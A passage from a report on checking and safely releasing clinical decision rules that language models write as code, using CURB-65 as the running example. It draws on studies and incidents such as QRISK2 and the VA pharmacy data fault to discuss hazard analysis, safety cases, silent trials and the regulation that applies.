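These studies used questions with fixed answers, but programs show the same pattern. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, gave 12 models 224 programming problems. A single program passed every test 88% of the time on average, and a majority vote among five programs raised this to 91%. The vote achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, or 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt made almost no difference. Failures overlapped most on edge cases, such as the largest and smallest allowed inputs. This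 is discouraging for clinical rules because many of their errors occur at boundaries.

People also make the same errors as each other. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers at two universities each independently wrote a program from the same specification for a missile defence system, and their programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected by chance. Many of the faulty programs made the same mistake. They needed the smallest circle that contains three points, but they used the circle that passes through all three, which can be much larger.

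Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. But one very bad program caused over half of the individual failures, and the other two programs in a group could usually outvote it. At the 95th percentile, failures fell only from 429 to 419, because a vote can't correct a mistake that most of the group makes.

Two clinicians who learned CURB-65 from the same inaccurate pocket card could likewise both approve `age > 65`. A clinician and a model may share fewer errors than two models do, but the studies above don't measure this. A hospital could test it by planting faults in the code and recording which ones each reviewer misses.

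### Using models to direct clinicians' time

Clinicians can use disagreements among a panel of models to decide where to look, although the panel is a poor way to make the final judgement. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. But at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of questions. An expert who examines the disagreements can recognise a correct answer that was outvoted because only a few models gave it. However, each additional model creates more disagreements to examine.

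With only two models, many errors cause no disagreement. In Gorbett and colleagues' experiments, disagreement with the second model exposed about 40% of the false claims that the more accurate model had accepted. The researchers also trained a detector to rank the remaining claims, which both models had accepted, from most to least likely to be false. Depending on the subject, 31% to 48% of the claims in the top tenth were false, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. The detector was much less reliable on kinds of claims it hadn't been trained on, so a hospital would need examples of errors in clinical rules to train its own.

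The second model should write its own version from the guideline before it sees the draft. Otherwise it may adopt the draft's interpretation, as models often do when they write tests from code. A solver can compare the two versions to look for patients who get different answers, and a clinician can often settle such a case from the guideline in a minute, without reading either program.

Using a model to choose which rules clinicians read can save them a lot of time. Suppose a hospital has 400 generated rules, 20 of them faulty, and its clinicians have time to read 80. If they choose at random, they will read about four of the faulty rules. If a model flags 80 rules that include 12 of the faulty ones, they will read all 12. Ye and colleagues used Gemini in a similar way to choose which benchmark answers physicians should check.

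The other eight faulty rules would then go into use without any clinician having read them. The hospital's clinicians could instead read 60 of the flagged rules and a random 20 of the other 320. They would read about nine faulty rules from the flagged group rather than 12, and have roughly a 40% chance of reading at least one that the model had missed. Over several guidelines, these random samples would show how often the model misses a fault. The clinicians shouldn't know which rules the model has flagged, since they might read the others less carefully. They should also read every rule that could seriously harm a patient if it were wrong, such as a drug dose or an exception for pregnancy, whether or not the model flagged it.

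## Why code that passes can still harm patients

The checks described so far examine the code, but its output also depends on the records it reads and the software around it. Either can change after the hospital finishes testing. Sound hand-written rules have failed in use in documented cases, and generated code will run in the same environment.

### Good rules with poor inputs

In MedDEx, the hybrid system that Lu and colleagues published in October 2026, a correct program still depends heavily on its inputs. A model reads the patient's record and fills in a form with fixed fields, such as whether surgeons have removed the tumour, and the rules use the form to choose a branch of the guideline. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the rules. The researchers audited the structure of the code, ran it on examples based on the guidelines, compared it with the source documents and read it themselves.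 They state that these checks are not independent clinical validation.

The rules did well when the reference answers came from the guidelines. On 7,458 cases based on 440 guideline decision trees, MedDEx scored 96.3 out of 100 for agreement with the reference conclusions. The best method that relied on a model to apply the guideline scored 83.7. On a multiple-choice test, the two approaches scored almost the same, partly because the rules often left several options open.

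A set of 1,000 real lung cancer records was harder. The rules had to assign each record to one of nine treatment scenarios, such as "resectable" (suitable for surgery). The choice depends heavily on the cancer's TNM stage, which describes the tumour, the affected lymph nodes and any spread to distant organs. Lu and colleagues kept the rule code the same and removed the parts of the system that prepare its inputs step by step.

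| Inputs to the rules | Agreement with the scenario in the clinician's plan |
|---|---|
| Full system | 67.0% |
| Without the program that calculates the stage | 65.3% |
| Also without the separate step for reading the stage | 54.5% |
| Also without the form, leaving a free-text summary and the model's own estimate of the stage | 24.7% |

A unit test of the code would give the same result in all four rows.

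Inputs were often wrong even in the full system, which assigned exactly the right stage to only 26.9% of patients. Many stages lead to the same scenario, so a wrong stage is sometimes harmless, but other mistakes can cause harm. One patient in the study had already had a small tumour removed. MedDEx read this record correctly, but if it had missed the operation, the rules would have reached their last line, which covers all remaining patients, and classed the tumour as resectable. The CURB-65 function has a similar last line, which suggests home treatment.

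When the rules and a model received the same form and the correct stage, the rules chose the same scenario as the clinician in 79.9% of cases and the model did so in at most 59.5%. Asking the model to reason step by step didn't help, and worked examples lowered its score. Most of the gap came from patients whose cancer had spread, for whom the rules scored 86.8% and the model at most 52.1%.

The models that read the records and chose the scenarios had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. A model as strong as the two that wrote the rules would probably do both jobs better. Lu and colleagues also didn't test a version that gives no answer when an important input is missing.

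The clinicians' plans are an imperfect reference. A keyword program extracted the scenario from each plan, and no independent panel judged whether the plan was right. If a doctor departed from the guideline because a patient was frail, rules that followed the guideline would count as wrong. The 79.9% therefore does not measure how often the code is correct. The fall from 67.0% to 24.7% is better evidence, because both figures use the same reference.

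### A model's answer inside a rule

Some rules need information that exists only in free text, which standard CQL can't read. *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language* (Eapen, Adaramewa and Li, 2026) describes a modified CQL engine that lets a condition refer to a clinical note. The engine turns the condition into a question, such as whether the note documents a heart attack, and a language model answers true or false. The rest of the rule then runs as usual.

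The researchers wrote 100 conditions about real hospital notes, half of them true. Phi-3-mini, a very small model, answered 72% correctly, with 17 false positives and 11 false negatives. Llama 3.1 8B answered 93% correctly, with three false positives and four false negatives.

Even with Llama's better result, a rule about an uncommon condition could wrongly flag many patients. If 20 out of 1,000 patients have the condition, the rule would find about 18 of them and wrongly flag about 59 of the other 980, so three-quarters of the flagged patients wouldn't have it. An answer of "false" may also mean only that the note didn't mention the condition, as with `not have` in ASP.

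A static check would pass such a rule because the condition is valid CQL. Finding the problem requires testing the rule on annotated notes that have the proportion of true answers the hospital expects in practice. Eapen and colleagues suggest that small models may be good enough for quality-of-care statistics, but they say that decision support needs stricter handling of errors, with uncertain answers going to a person.

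### Data that change on the way

Coded data can also be wrong by the time they reach a rule. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally*, a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), describes a coding error that arose while the VA was replacing its records system. Because of the error, hospitals with the new system sent inaccurate drug and allergy information to hospitals with the old one. According to The Hospitalist, the old system used the drug identifiers in that information to check whether a new prescription was safe given the patient's existing drugs and allergies.

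In March 2023, staff at one of the older sites noticed a wrong medication order, which led to the discovery of the fault. A speaker at a U.S. congressional hearing said the fault might affect at least 250,000 veterans. MDedge reported that mail-order pharmacy data from about 120,000 patients were still incorrect almost a year after the discovery. In February 2025, VA OIG marked its recommendation to correct the data as carried out.

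Tests of the safety rules would have passed, because the rules were correct. The useful test would have been to enter a patient's drugs in the new system and check what arrived in the old one. FedScoop's *VA has ‘unresolved’ patient safety issues with pharmacy software, OIG says* reports that the inspectors found neither the supplier, Oracle, nor the VA office in charge had tested the accuracy of the data after transmission.

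In England, a similar fault gave patients wrong scores for years. QRISK2 estimates a person's risk of a heart attack or stroke over the next ten years, and family doctors use it to decide whom to offer statins, which lower cholesterol. The company TPP built it into SystmOne, a records system for general practices. Digital Health's *QRisk2 in TPP “fixed” but up to 270,000 patients affected* (2016) reports TPP's explanation that the tool lacked some clinical codes before TPP integrated it, and that TPP then made mistakes when matching QRISK2's codes to the different set SystmOne used.

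Some scores had been wrong since 2009, but TPP identified the cause only in April 2016. The fault affected 260,000 to 270,000 patients, about 100 in each of 2,600 practices. Pulse, a magazine for family doctors, reported that pop-up messages had warned doctors of possible inaccuracy for some months before TPP withdrew the tool. The medicines regulator, MHRA (2016), confirmed in June that TPP had fixed the problem and judged the overall risk to patients low.

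*QRISK2 review process* (Geddes, 2016), a letter from NHS England to general practices, explains that the error occurred only when the calculator took its inputs from the patient's record. When a doctor typed them in, the score was right. Unit tests supply the inputs directly, so they would have passed.

A metamorphic test could have caught the fault before release. The tester scores the same patient twice, once from the record and once from typed values, and checks that the two scores match, so nobody needs to know the correct score. The test works only if some of the patients have the affected codes, so it should use many real records.

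### Alerts that stop without anyone noticing

*Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (Wright, Hickman and colleagues, 2016) investigates four faults in the alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston. People had written the alert rules, and the hospital had advanced tools for managing them.

| Alert | Cause of the fault | Duration | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thyroid test for patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug | The drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099, but the rule still looked for 40 | Over 3 years | 9,774 alerts missing |
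| Lead test for two-year-olds | Somebody added conditions on sex and smoking without filling in any values, so the rule was always false | 850 days | 176,708 alerts missing |
| All reminders | A software upgrade made reminders appear for the wrong patients | A few days | 859,182 extra alerts |
| Aspirin or a similar drug for heart disease | After a restart, a separate drug database reported that no drugs belonged to this class | 19 days | 69,592 extra alerts |

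The number of patients affected is smaller, because the same alert can appear several times for one patient.

Doctors reported the extra alerts almost immediately. During the faulty upgrade, a mammogram recommendation appeared in the record of a healthy two-month-old boy. The missing alerts went unnoticed for much longer. One of the researchers discovered the amiodarone fault by chance when the alert failed to appear during a demonstration. The number of alerts had fallen only gradually because the records of patients already taking the drug still used its old code. The team then plotted how often each of the hospital's 201 active alerts had appeared, and found the gap in the lead alerts.

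The amiodarone rule was correct when the hospital released it, so no earlier check could have found the fault. Looking up every medical code again after each change to the code list would have found it. To catch the fault in the lead alert, the hospital needed to rerun its annotated cases after every edit, including the cases for rules that nobody meant to change. A solver that checks for dead rules could also have caught that fault, provided its formulas treated an empty condition as false, as the hospital's software did. Running the same cases on the upgraded software before it went live could have prevented the flood of reminders.

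The aspirin rule was sound, but the fault was in the database it consulted. A tester could still have prepared for this by simulating an empty database reply and requiring the program to report a problem instead of concluding that nobody was taking aspirin.

CURB-65 could fail in the same way as the amiodarone alert. If a laboratory gave its urea test a new code, a program that treats a missing result as normal would stop adding the urea point. Scores would then range from 0 to 4 instead of 0 to 5, and few doctors would notice.

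Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 of the senior doctors who oversee hospital computer systems. All but two reported at least one malfunction. Twenty-four had learned of malfunctions from users, and nine had found them through ongoing testing. None was totally confident that existing procedures would catch every fault before it reached a user. The sample was small and not representative, but *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) found similar patterns across organisations and record systems.

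Users do not reliably find faults. *Strategies used to detect and mitigate system-related errors over time* (Kinlay, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research at two hospitals that found 493 medication errors linked to the record system. Staff had detected only 13% of them.

### Eye drops and nasal sprays

A value set can be wrong even if every code in it is valid. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine faults in how software handled the route by which patients take a drug. Six caused the software to flag or include patients wrongly, and the other three prevented an alert from appearing when it should have.

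One of the missing alerts recommended support for smokers who weren't taking anything to help them quit. Its list of treatments included varenicline, which was available only as a tablet when the hospital built the list. In 2021 the US Food and Drug Administration approved a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes, and the hospital's software automatically added it to the list, so the alert stopped appearing for smokers who used the spray. One of the researchers found the fault after seeing a Facebook advertisement for the spray.

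At several organisations, an alert recommended beta-blockers, which slow the heart, for certain heart patients. It did not appear for patients who used timolol eye drops for glaucoma, because timolol is also a beta-blocker. Another alert should have warned doctors who prescribed two drugs that prevent blood clots. A general setting turned off duplicate warnings when drugs were given by different routes, so prescribing a tablet and an injection together produced no warning.

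An annotated case with timolol eye drops would have exposed the second fault, and one with a tablet and an injection the third. A pharmacist could also have noticed the eye drops on a list of products, but probably not on a list of ingredients. The varenicline list contained no mistake before 2021. Wright and colleagues recommend considering a limit on the route even for drugs that currently have only one route, which would have kept the spray off the list. They also suggest an automatic report whenever a drug already on a list becomes available in a new form.

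### Guidelines that conflict or change

Two rules can each match their source guideline and still give opposite advice about a patient with more than one illness. *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* examines 12 Chinese guidelines on SGLT2 inhibitors, diabetes drugs that also protect the heart and kidneys. A language model turned the recommendations into rules, a person corrected the rules, and a solver compared them in pairs.

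The solver found 37 pairs of rules that gave opposite advice for exactly the same patients. For example, one rule continued the drug for patients on dialysis and another stopped it. In another 115 pairs, a rule for a narrow group clashed with a rule for a broader one. The largest group by far, 2,442 pairs, conflicted only in patients who met two separate conditions. For example, a patient who has diabetes, reduced kidney function and symptoms of low blood pressure matches one rule that recommends the drug and another that forbids it.

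The total number of conflicts makes the disagreement look larger than it is. Every rule that recommends the drug conflicts with every rule that forbids it if one patient could meet both conditions, so 50 rules of each kind could produce 2,500 conflicts. Doctors routinely let a warning override a general recommendation, but a program will do so only if somebody has written that priority into it.

A solver's conflict query can find these pairs before release, but only if the hospital checks new rules together with the ones it already uses. A pipeline that translates and checks one guideline at a time will miss conflicts with the others. The solver also needs accurate rules. Before correction, only 80.1% of the 565 rules matched the text exactly. More than half of the errors involved lost context. For example, a rule from a section on type 2 diabetes no longer mentioned diabetes.

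Recommendations can also add up to too much treatment without contradicting each other. *Adoption of Clinical Decision Support in Multimorbidity* describes a study that applied existing guidelines to an imaginary 79-year-old woman with five common conditions. Following them all, she would take 12 drugs in 19 doses a day, plus 14 other tasks such as exercise and self-monitoring. A conflict query can miss this problem, so a clinician would have to look at the combined output for a whole patient.

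Guidelines also change after the code is in use. In 2014, NICE lowered the threshold for offering statins from a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 20% to 10%. A program that correctly implemented the old guideline would then have failed to suggest a statin for a patient with a 15% risk. It would still have passed all its original tests, because their expected answers came from the old guideline. The only protection at release is to record which version of the guideline the code follows and who must watch for the next one.

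The change also made the QRISK2 fault more serious. Before 2014, if the calculator showed 9% for a patient whose real risk was 12%, the mistake had no effect on the advice about statins. Under the new threshold, the same mistake could mean the patient was not offered treatment.

### Advice that doctors ignore or trust too much

A correct alert helps only if somebody acts on it. *WHERE DOES RESPONSIBILITY LIE?* (Prictor, 2022) cites research in which clinicians disabled or ignored alerts in 49% to 96% of cases. Even if a new rule is always right, its alerts will appear among the others, and a doctor who has dismissed 20 useless warnings that day may dismiss them too. Fidelity tests can't detect this, and silent running can't either, because doctors never see the output.

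Doctors who expect software to warn them about unsafe doses may also take the absence of a warning as a sign that a dose is safe. Prictor describes a large Korean hospital that introduced software to stop dangerous prescriptions of high-risk drugs. Orders above the maximum dose became less common, but nine still got through because of an error in the program. None got through after the hospital corrected it. Prictor doesn't say what the error was, but test orders just above each drug's maximum dose would be the obvious check.

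Radiologists who followed incorrect suggestions showed that wrong advice can be just as persuasive. Prictor adapts a real case report into a hypothetical one about a patient recovering from a heart attack, who already takes a drug that is both an alpha-blocker and a beta-blocker. The drug database puts such drugs in a separate class, so an alert misses the beta-blocker and recommends adding one. The doctor agrees, and in Prictor's version the patient dies of an overdose. Testing the alert on one annotated case with a combined drug would have exposed the fault.

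Prictor concludes that Australian law still relies mainly on the clinician to notice faulty advice. Clinicians will find this hard when the advice looks reasonable, and almost impossible when the fault is an alert that never appears.

### What a 1% error rate means

Suppose a group of hospitals runs a CURB-65 program on 10,000 patients with pneumonia, and it gives 100 of them (1%) the wrong score. The harm depends on which patients get the wrong score. Suppose also that doctors always follow the program's advice, and that sending home a patient who needs hospital care raises the risk of death by half. The normal risk of death is about 9% for patients with 2 points and about 20% for those with 3 or more.

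| The 100 wrong scores | Effect on the advice | Extra deaths |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points shown as 5 | None | 0 |
| 1 point shown as 2 | Doctors consider hospital care for patients who could go home | 0 |
| 2 points shown as 1 | Patients who may need hospital care go home | 4.5 |
| 3 or more points shown as 1 | Severely ill patients go home | 10 |

All four programs are 99% accurate. The last pattern could arise if 100 severely ill patients came from another hospital, their breathing rates and blood pressures didn't transfer with their records, and the program treated the missing values as normal. A test set without such patients would show no errors.

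The numbers would be lower in practice, because doctors would overrule some of the advice. They would probably overrule it most often for patients who looked very ill, and less often for a patient with 2 points who seemed well.

NHS England faced the same problem when deciding which patients with QRISK2 scores doctors should review first. The average difference between the old and new scores was fairly small. According to Geddes, the main clinical risk was to patients whose score had crossed a treatment threshold. The first group for review included people who weren't taking statins and whose risk had risen from below 20% to 20% or more.

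## Deciding whether the code may go live

After the checks, somebody at the hospital has to decide whether doctors may see the program's output. Starting from the possible harms and asking what would prevent each one is safer than relying on the number of passed tests, because a hundred wrong scores can cause ten deaths or none, depending on which patients get them.

### Listing the hazards

In a hazard analysis, a team takes each wrong output and works out whom it would hurt, how badly and how often, and what might stop it from affecting the patient. For CURB-65, the list could start like this:

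| Wrong output | Possible harm | How often | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 instead of 2 | A sick patient goes home and may die | Weekly if the urea point fails, a few times a year if only 65-year-olds lose a point | A doctor who notices that the patient looks ill |
| 2 instead of 3 | Staff watch a severely ill patient less closely | Similar, from the same causes | Later observations on the ward |
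| 2 instead of 1 | An unnecessary hospital stay | Often, if American urea results arrive unconverted | A unit check, or a doctor's judgement |
| No score | A short delay | Whenever a result is missing | The doctor sees the gap and adds up the points by hand |
| Another patient's score | Any of the above | Rarely, mostly after software changes | The patient's name and readings beside the score |

Rough numbers help to rank the hazards. Suppose a hospital treats 1,000 patients with pneumonia a year, and a new laboratory code stops the program from finding urea results, which lowers 100 scores from 2 to 1. Doctors overrule the program for 60 of these patients and send the other 40 home, which raises their risk of death from 9% to 13.5% and causes 1.8 extra deaths a year. If the error is instead that the program has `age > 65` instead of `age >= 65`, perhaps five patients a year score 1 rather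 than 2 and two of them go home, which causes about one extra death every 11 years.

These figures are guesses, but the gap between them is so wide that better estimates probably wouldn't reverse their order. A tester can find the age error with one invented patient. The urea fault can occur even if the code is perfect, so the hospital should put more of its effort into the laboratory connection.

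The chance that software will fail is usually the hardest figure to estimate. IEC 62304, the international standard for medical device software, sorts software into safety classes without requiring that estimate. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy on medical device rules, manufacturers must assume when assigning a class that the software fails, and then consider the consequences. The class determines how strict the development process has to be, but doesn't predict how often the software will fail.

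The team also needs to record what it did about each hazard. NHS England's *Clinical Safety*, a set of requirements for suppliers, calls for a hazard log that follows every hazard from detection through evaluation and mitigation to monitoring, with version numbers or timestamps. If testing exposed `age > 65` as an error, the log would include the correction and the test that now checks for that error.

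### Making the case for release

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, with evidence for each step. *Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*, a study protocol, traces the method to the nuclear industry and says that British railways, the military and petrochemical companies later adopted it. The argument usually concerns risk. Its writers have to show that they understand all the relevant hazards and have dealt with them sufficiently, whereas a compliance approach only requires showing that the developer followed a technical standard.

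For CURB-65, the main claim might be that doctors in one emergency department can safely use the program to help decide where to treat adults with pneumonia. That claim depends on several others:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital reads the guideline sensibly | A record of each choice, approved by clinicians | A newer guideline |
| The code matches that reading | Boundary tests, annotated cases, clinical review, comparison with an independent version | A misreading that the code and the checks share |
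| Every patient gets one answer or a clear refusal | Static and solver checks | A false background fact given to the solver |
| The right data reach the code | Tests that start from the patient's record, silent running | A later change to the laboratory's codes |
| Doctors can recognise and overrule a wrong score | A pilot with real users | A busy shift, or too much trust in the program |
| The hospital will notice if the program stops working | Trial alarms with a deliberately broken data feed | Nobody reads the alarms |

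Each check is evidence only for the claim it tests. For example, a formal proof that the code meets its specification is not evidence that the urea results come from the right patient.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) sorts evidence into kinds that include tests, benchmark comparisons, risk calculations, expert judgement and explanations of how a model works internally. A reviewer of generated code doesn't need that last kind, because once the program is final, the reviewer can read it directly.

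The people who write a safety case usually want the release to go ahead, so they may overlook evidence against it. The hospital should ask somebody outside the team to look for a patient or situation that disproves one of the safety case's claims.

### Silent running

The claim about data is hard to support without running the code silently on the hospital's live systems. *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities* recommends locking the version first, then measuring missing data, delays, changes in the data over time and the number of alerts. These measurements also suit fixed code.

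For CURB-65, a nurse or doctor can work out the score from the chart without seeing the program's answer, and a second program can compare the two scores. The hospital should compare the number of patients scored with the number admitted or treated for pneumonia, because a patient the program never scored won't show up as a disagreement when scores are compared. It should also check that scores arrive on time, because a correct score is useless once the patient has gone home.

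To settle each disagreement between the nurse and the program, two clinicians could judge it separately, without knowing which answer came from the program, and a third could decide if they differ. They should record the cause as well as the right answer, because a mistake in the code, a wrong reading in the record, an unclear guideline and a slip by the nurse all need different remedies. The clinicians should also check a sample of the cases where the nurse and the program agreed, since both may have used the same wrong blood pressure.

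Hiding the output raises an ethical problem if the program gives a 4 to a patient whose doctor is about to send them home. The hospital can have a clinician outside the treating team watch for such cases and call the doctor. These calls make the trial slightly less silent, so the hospital has to note each one when it analyses the results.

The length of the trial depends on how rare the errors are. At 1,000 patients a year, an error that affects 2% of them has a 95% chance of appearing within about eight weeks. For the missing systolic condition, which changed one score in 821, reaching the same chance would take about two and a half years. Few hospitals would wait that long, so they need invented cases for rare combinations and can also run the code on several years of old records. But old records don't show whether data arrive in time, and staff may have corrected them since. A summer trial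 may also miss problems that appear when wards fill up in winter.

*Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Emergency Medicine*, an expert consensus, suggests silent deployment for high-risk tools and shorter silent trials for lower-risk ones. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, hospital staff said silent mode helped new alerts succeed because it shows how often an alert fires and how accurate it is before anyone decides to use it.

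One published example is an alert for patients with very high LDL cholesterol, used at Mayo Clinic sites in several US states and described in *Effect of clinical decision support for severe hypercholesterolemia on low-density lipoprotein cholesterol levels*. The alert fired for 901 patients in silent mode and 970 in active mode. If the two periods were about the same length, the silent run predicted the workload well. These totals don't show how many patients the alert missed. To study what changed once doctors saw the alert, the researchers used patients from the silent run as a comparison group. They matched 800 patients from each period, whose average LDL was almost the same when the alert fired (211.3 and 209.8 mg/dL).

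Such trials have no common method. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a vendor's summary of *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, reports that the reviewers screened 891 articles and included 75. Many of the studies measured technical accuracy but neglected how people would use the tool. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that how researchers ran the trials and what they measured varied hugely. The review covers AI models, but a hospital that reports a successful silent trial of fixed rules should likewise state how many patients the trial included, who judged the disagreements and which cases never occurred.

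### Release in stages

Silent running can't show how doctors will respond to the output. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories*, a review of AI in women's reproductive health, therefore recommends a small pilot next. The pilot should examine whether clinicians understand the advice, why they override it and what happens when the system fails. A later study with a comparison group can measure the effect on patients.

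The hospital could then reduce its checks in steps. For CURB-65, doctors might work out the score themselves for the first 100 patients before they see the program's answer. A reviewer could check each of the next 400 scores within a day, and then those of ten random patients a week. If the first 100 scores are all correct, the error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 500 correct scores it could still be as high as 0.6%. At ten patients a week, it could take about 30 weeks to have a 95% chance of finding an error that affects 1% of patients.

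The hospital therefore also needs counts that include every patient. Suppose 40% of its pneumonia patients normally earn the urea point, and it sees about 20 patients a week. The chance that none of them earns the point in a given week is less than one in 10,000, so the hospital should investigate if that happens even once. It should compare each week's count with a long baseline as well as with the previous week, because the amiodarone alerts at Brigham and Women's Hospital faded too slowly for the change from one week to the next to stand out.

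The *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, written by a working group of the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), recommends tracking how often clinicians override advice because they think it unsafe. It sets no acceptable rate and advises watching the trend. A low rate may mean that the advice is good or that clinicians trust it too much. The rate also leaves out alerts that should have appeared but didn't.

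Some of the group's suggested benchmarks are too lenient for fixed rules. One requires at least 90% agreement with specialty guidelines, but a CURB-65 program that used `age > 65` instead of `age >= 65` would easily pass, since few patients are exactly 65. Where the guideline is clear, the code should match it every time. Another benchmark, which limits the difference in performance between sites to 5% to 10%, could be more useful for finding a hospital whose data arrive in the wrong units.

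Hospitals can also search reports that staff already write. Kinlay and colleagues interviewed 25 people at three Sydney hospitals, where front-line clinicians found most of the errors linked to the record system. The computer team also ran monthly reports of pharmacists' interventions to look for patterns. Such reports can show that an apparently isolated mistake keeps happening.

The team should write its rules for stopping the program before release, when nobody is yet defending a live system. *From static snapshots to longitudinal trajectories* recommends suspending a system if required inputs are unavailable or performance falls outside set limits. For CURB-65, the team could suspend the program if it displays a score of 0 or 1 for even one severely ill patient, or if missing urea results suddenly rise. Staff must be able to switch the program off quickly. Khozam (2025), in *We need to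 act fast to close the NHS AI safety gap*, argues that clinical teams should own version records, audit trails and rollback (returning to an earlier version). Rollback won't help if the fault is in the laboratory feed, so doctors also need a way to calculate the score without the program.

The hospital should rerun all the tests after any change to the guideline, a value set or a connected system. An update to the language model doesn't alter code that the hospital already uses. But if the new model redrafts the code, the result is a new program, and the model may have changed lines that nobody asked it to touch. A solver can list patients who get different answers from the old and new versions. For systems in which a model keeps working after release, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends that the hospital also consider validating the system again when the model's prompts,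 instructions or knowledge sources change.

Prictor quotes a clinician who investigated the original beta-blocker case and called retesting after changes "a daunting task", because hospitals depend on many external systems, which different departments manage. Automatic tests take little effort to rerun, but someone still has to learn of each change.

### What the rules require

None of the main rules sets separate requirements for code written by a language model, although the EU's AI Act is open to interpretation on this point.

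In the United States, the first question is whether the program counts as a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four conditions that take software outside that definition. The program must not analyse medical images or signals, such as a continuous stream of readings. It must work with ordinary medical information, support a health professional's decision without directing it, and let the professional independently review the basis for its advice. The guidance isn't binding, but the conditions come from the law.

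CURB-65 uses single readings and a blood test result, so it should meet the conditions on data, but a version that analysed continuous breathing measurements from a bedside monitor would not. The conditions on advice are harder to apply. The FDA places software that lists guideline-based test and treatment options for pneumonia outside the device rules, but it treats a program that tells doctors whether to transfer a stroke patient as a device, because the advice is specific and urgent. Software that shows a CURB-65 score with its five inputs and a set of options looks more like the pneumonia example, while an alarm that tells staff to admit the patient at once looks more like the stroke one.

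The FDA also recommends that software identify its guideline by date or version, describe its validation in plain language and report missing inputs. The short Python function from the start of this report would not meet the last recommendation, because it treats an empty confusion value as a patient who isn't confused and doesn't report that the value is missing. The guidance mentions AI only in a list of possible methods and doesn't distinguish code by who or what wrote it.

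The current guidance follows a loosening of the rules. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) note in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that the FDA issued the January revision without asking for public comment, which they call unusual for changes of that size. A day later the agency withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). If fewer programs count as devices, hospitals will have to judge more of them for themselves.

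If a program is a device, IEC 62304 describes how to develop and maintain it. The current version dates from 2006 and was amended in 2015. According to the Johner Institute, its main parts include written requirements, design, testing, release, version and change control, and a process for resolving problems. BioT, a company that sells software for medical devices, argues that AI-written code is conventional software under this standard, so the developer still needs to trace each requirement to a test. A second edition will also cover health software that isn't a device, but the Johner Institute doesn't expect it before 2028 or 2029. According to IntuitionLabs, another vendor, the July 2026 draft puts its advice on AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements.

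ISO (2026) published guidance on managing risks in devices that use machine learning, but the guidance excludes devices that use large language models. Even without that exclusion, it would probably not cover generated code, because the finished program contains no machine learning.

In England, the clinical safety standard DCB0129 applies to manufacturers of health software and DCB0160 applies to the organisations that use it, so a hospital that generates its own code would in effect need to satisfy both. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* explains that each requires a clinical safety officer, a senior clinician with current professional registration. Manufacturers also need a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report. According to NHS guidance, a manufacturer must complete DCB0129 even if it has already followed ISO 14971, the international standard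 for managing risks in medical devices.

Health bodies have a legal duty to "have regard to" the standards, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. This is weaker than a duty to comply, although NHS pages call the standards mandatory. Newer laws allow a duty to comply, which future versions of the standards will probably use. NHS England also acknowledges that the current versions, from 2018, don't adequately address AI, and it describes no special requirement for machine-written code.

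Enforcement is a bigger weakness. Researchers quoted in BMJ Group's *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation* found that nobody routinely monitors or enforces compliance. According to EMJ's *Digital Clinical Safety Gaps In NHS*, their study left out primary care. Yet the QRISK2 fault went unnoticed there for years. Programs that are medical devices must also satisfy Britain's device regulations. The law firm Bird & Bird reported in October 2025 that these regulations had no binding changes for AI.

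In the EU, Rule 11 of the Medical Device Regulation puts most software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher, which means an outside body assesses it. The class rises if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death, as one based on CURB-65 could. Hospitals that build devices for their own use can avoid many of the requirements, but they must explain why no equivalent product on the market meets their patients' needs. That would be difficult for CURB-65, because many calculators for it already exist.

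The AI Act adds duties on risk management, data, transparency and human oversight for AI inside a device. Its introductory text excludes systems that follow "rules defined solely by natural persons". If a model drafted the CURB-65 rules from a human guideline and clinicians approved them, lawyers could disagree about whether this exclusion applies. The Python version seems more natural to treat as ordinary software, because it only makes comparisons and adds up points. An ASP version might count as AI even if a person wrote every line, because the same text includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge. The European Commission proposed changes to both laws in late 2025, so a hospital needs to check the current wording before release.

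### Whether reviewers can keep up

Supporters of generated code can point out that it is easier to approve than a model's judgement. A doctor can see which of the five CURB-65 conditions earned a point and compare each one with the guideline. If a model decides each case afresh, an approver can check only a sample of its past decisions, and the next patient may differ from the patients in that sample. Fixed code also makes it easier to meet the FDA's condition that doctors can review the basis for the advice.

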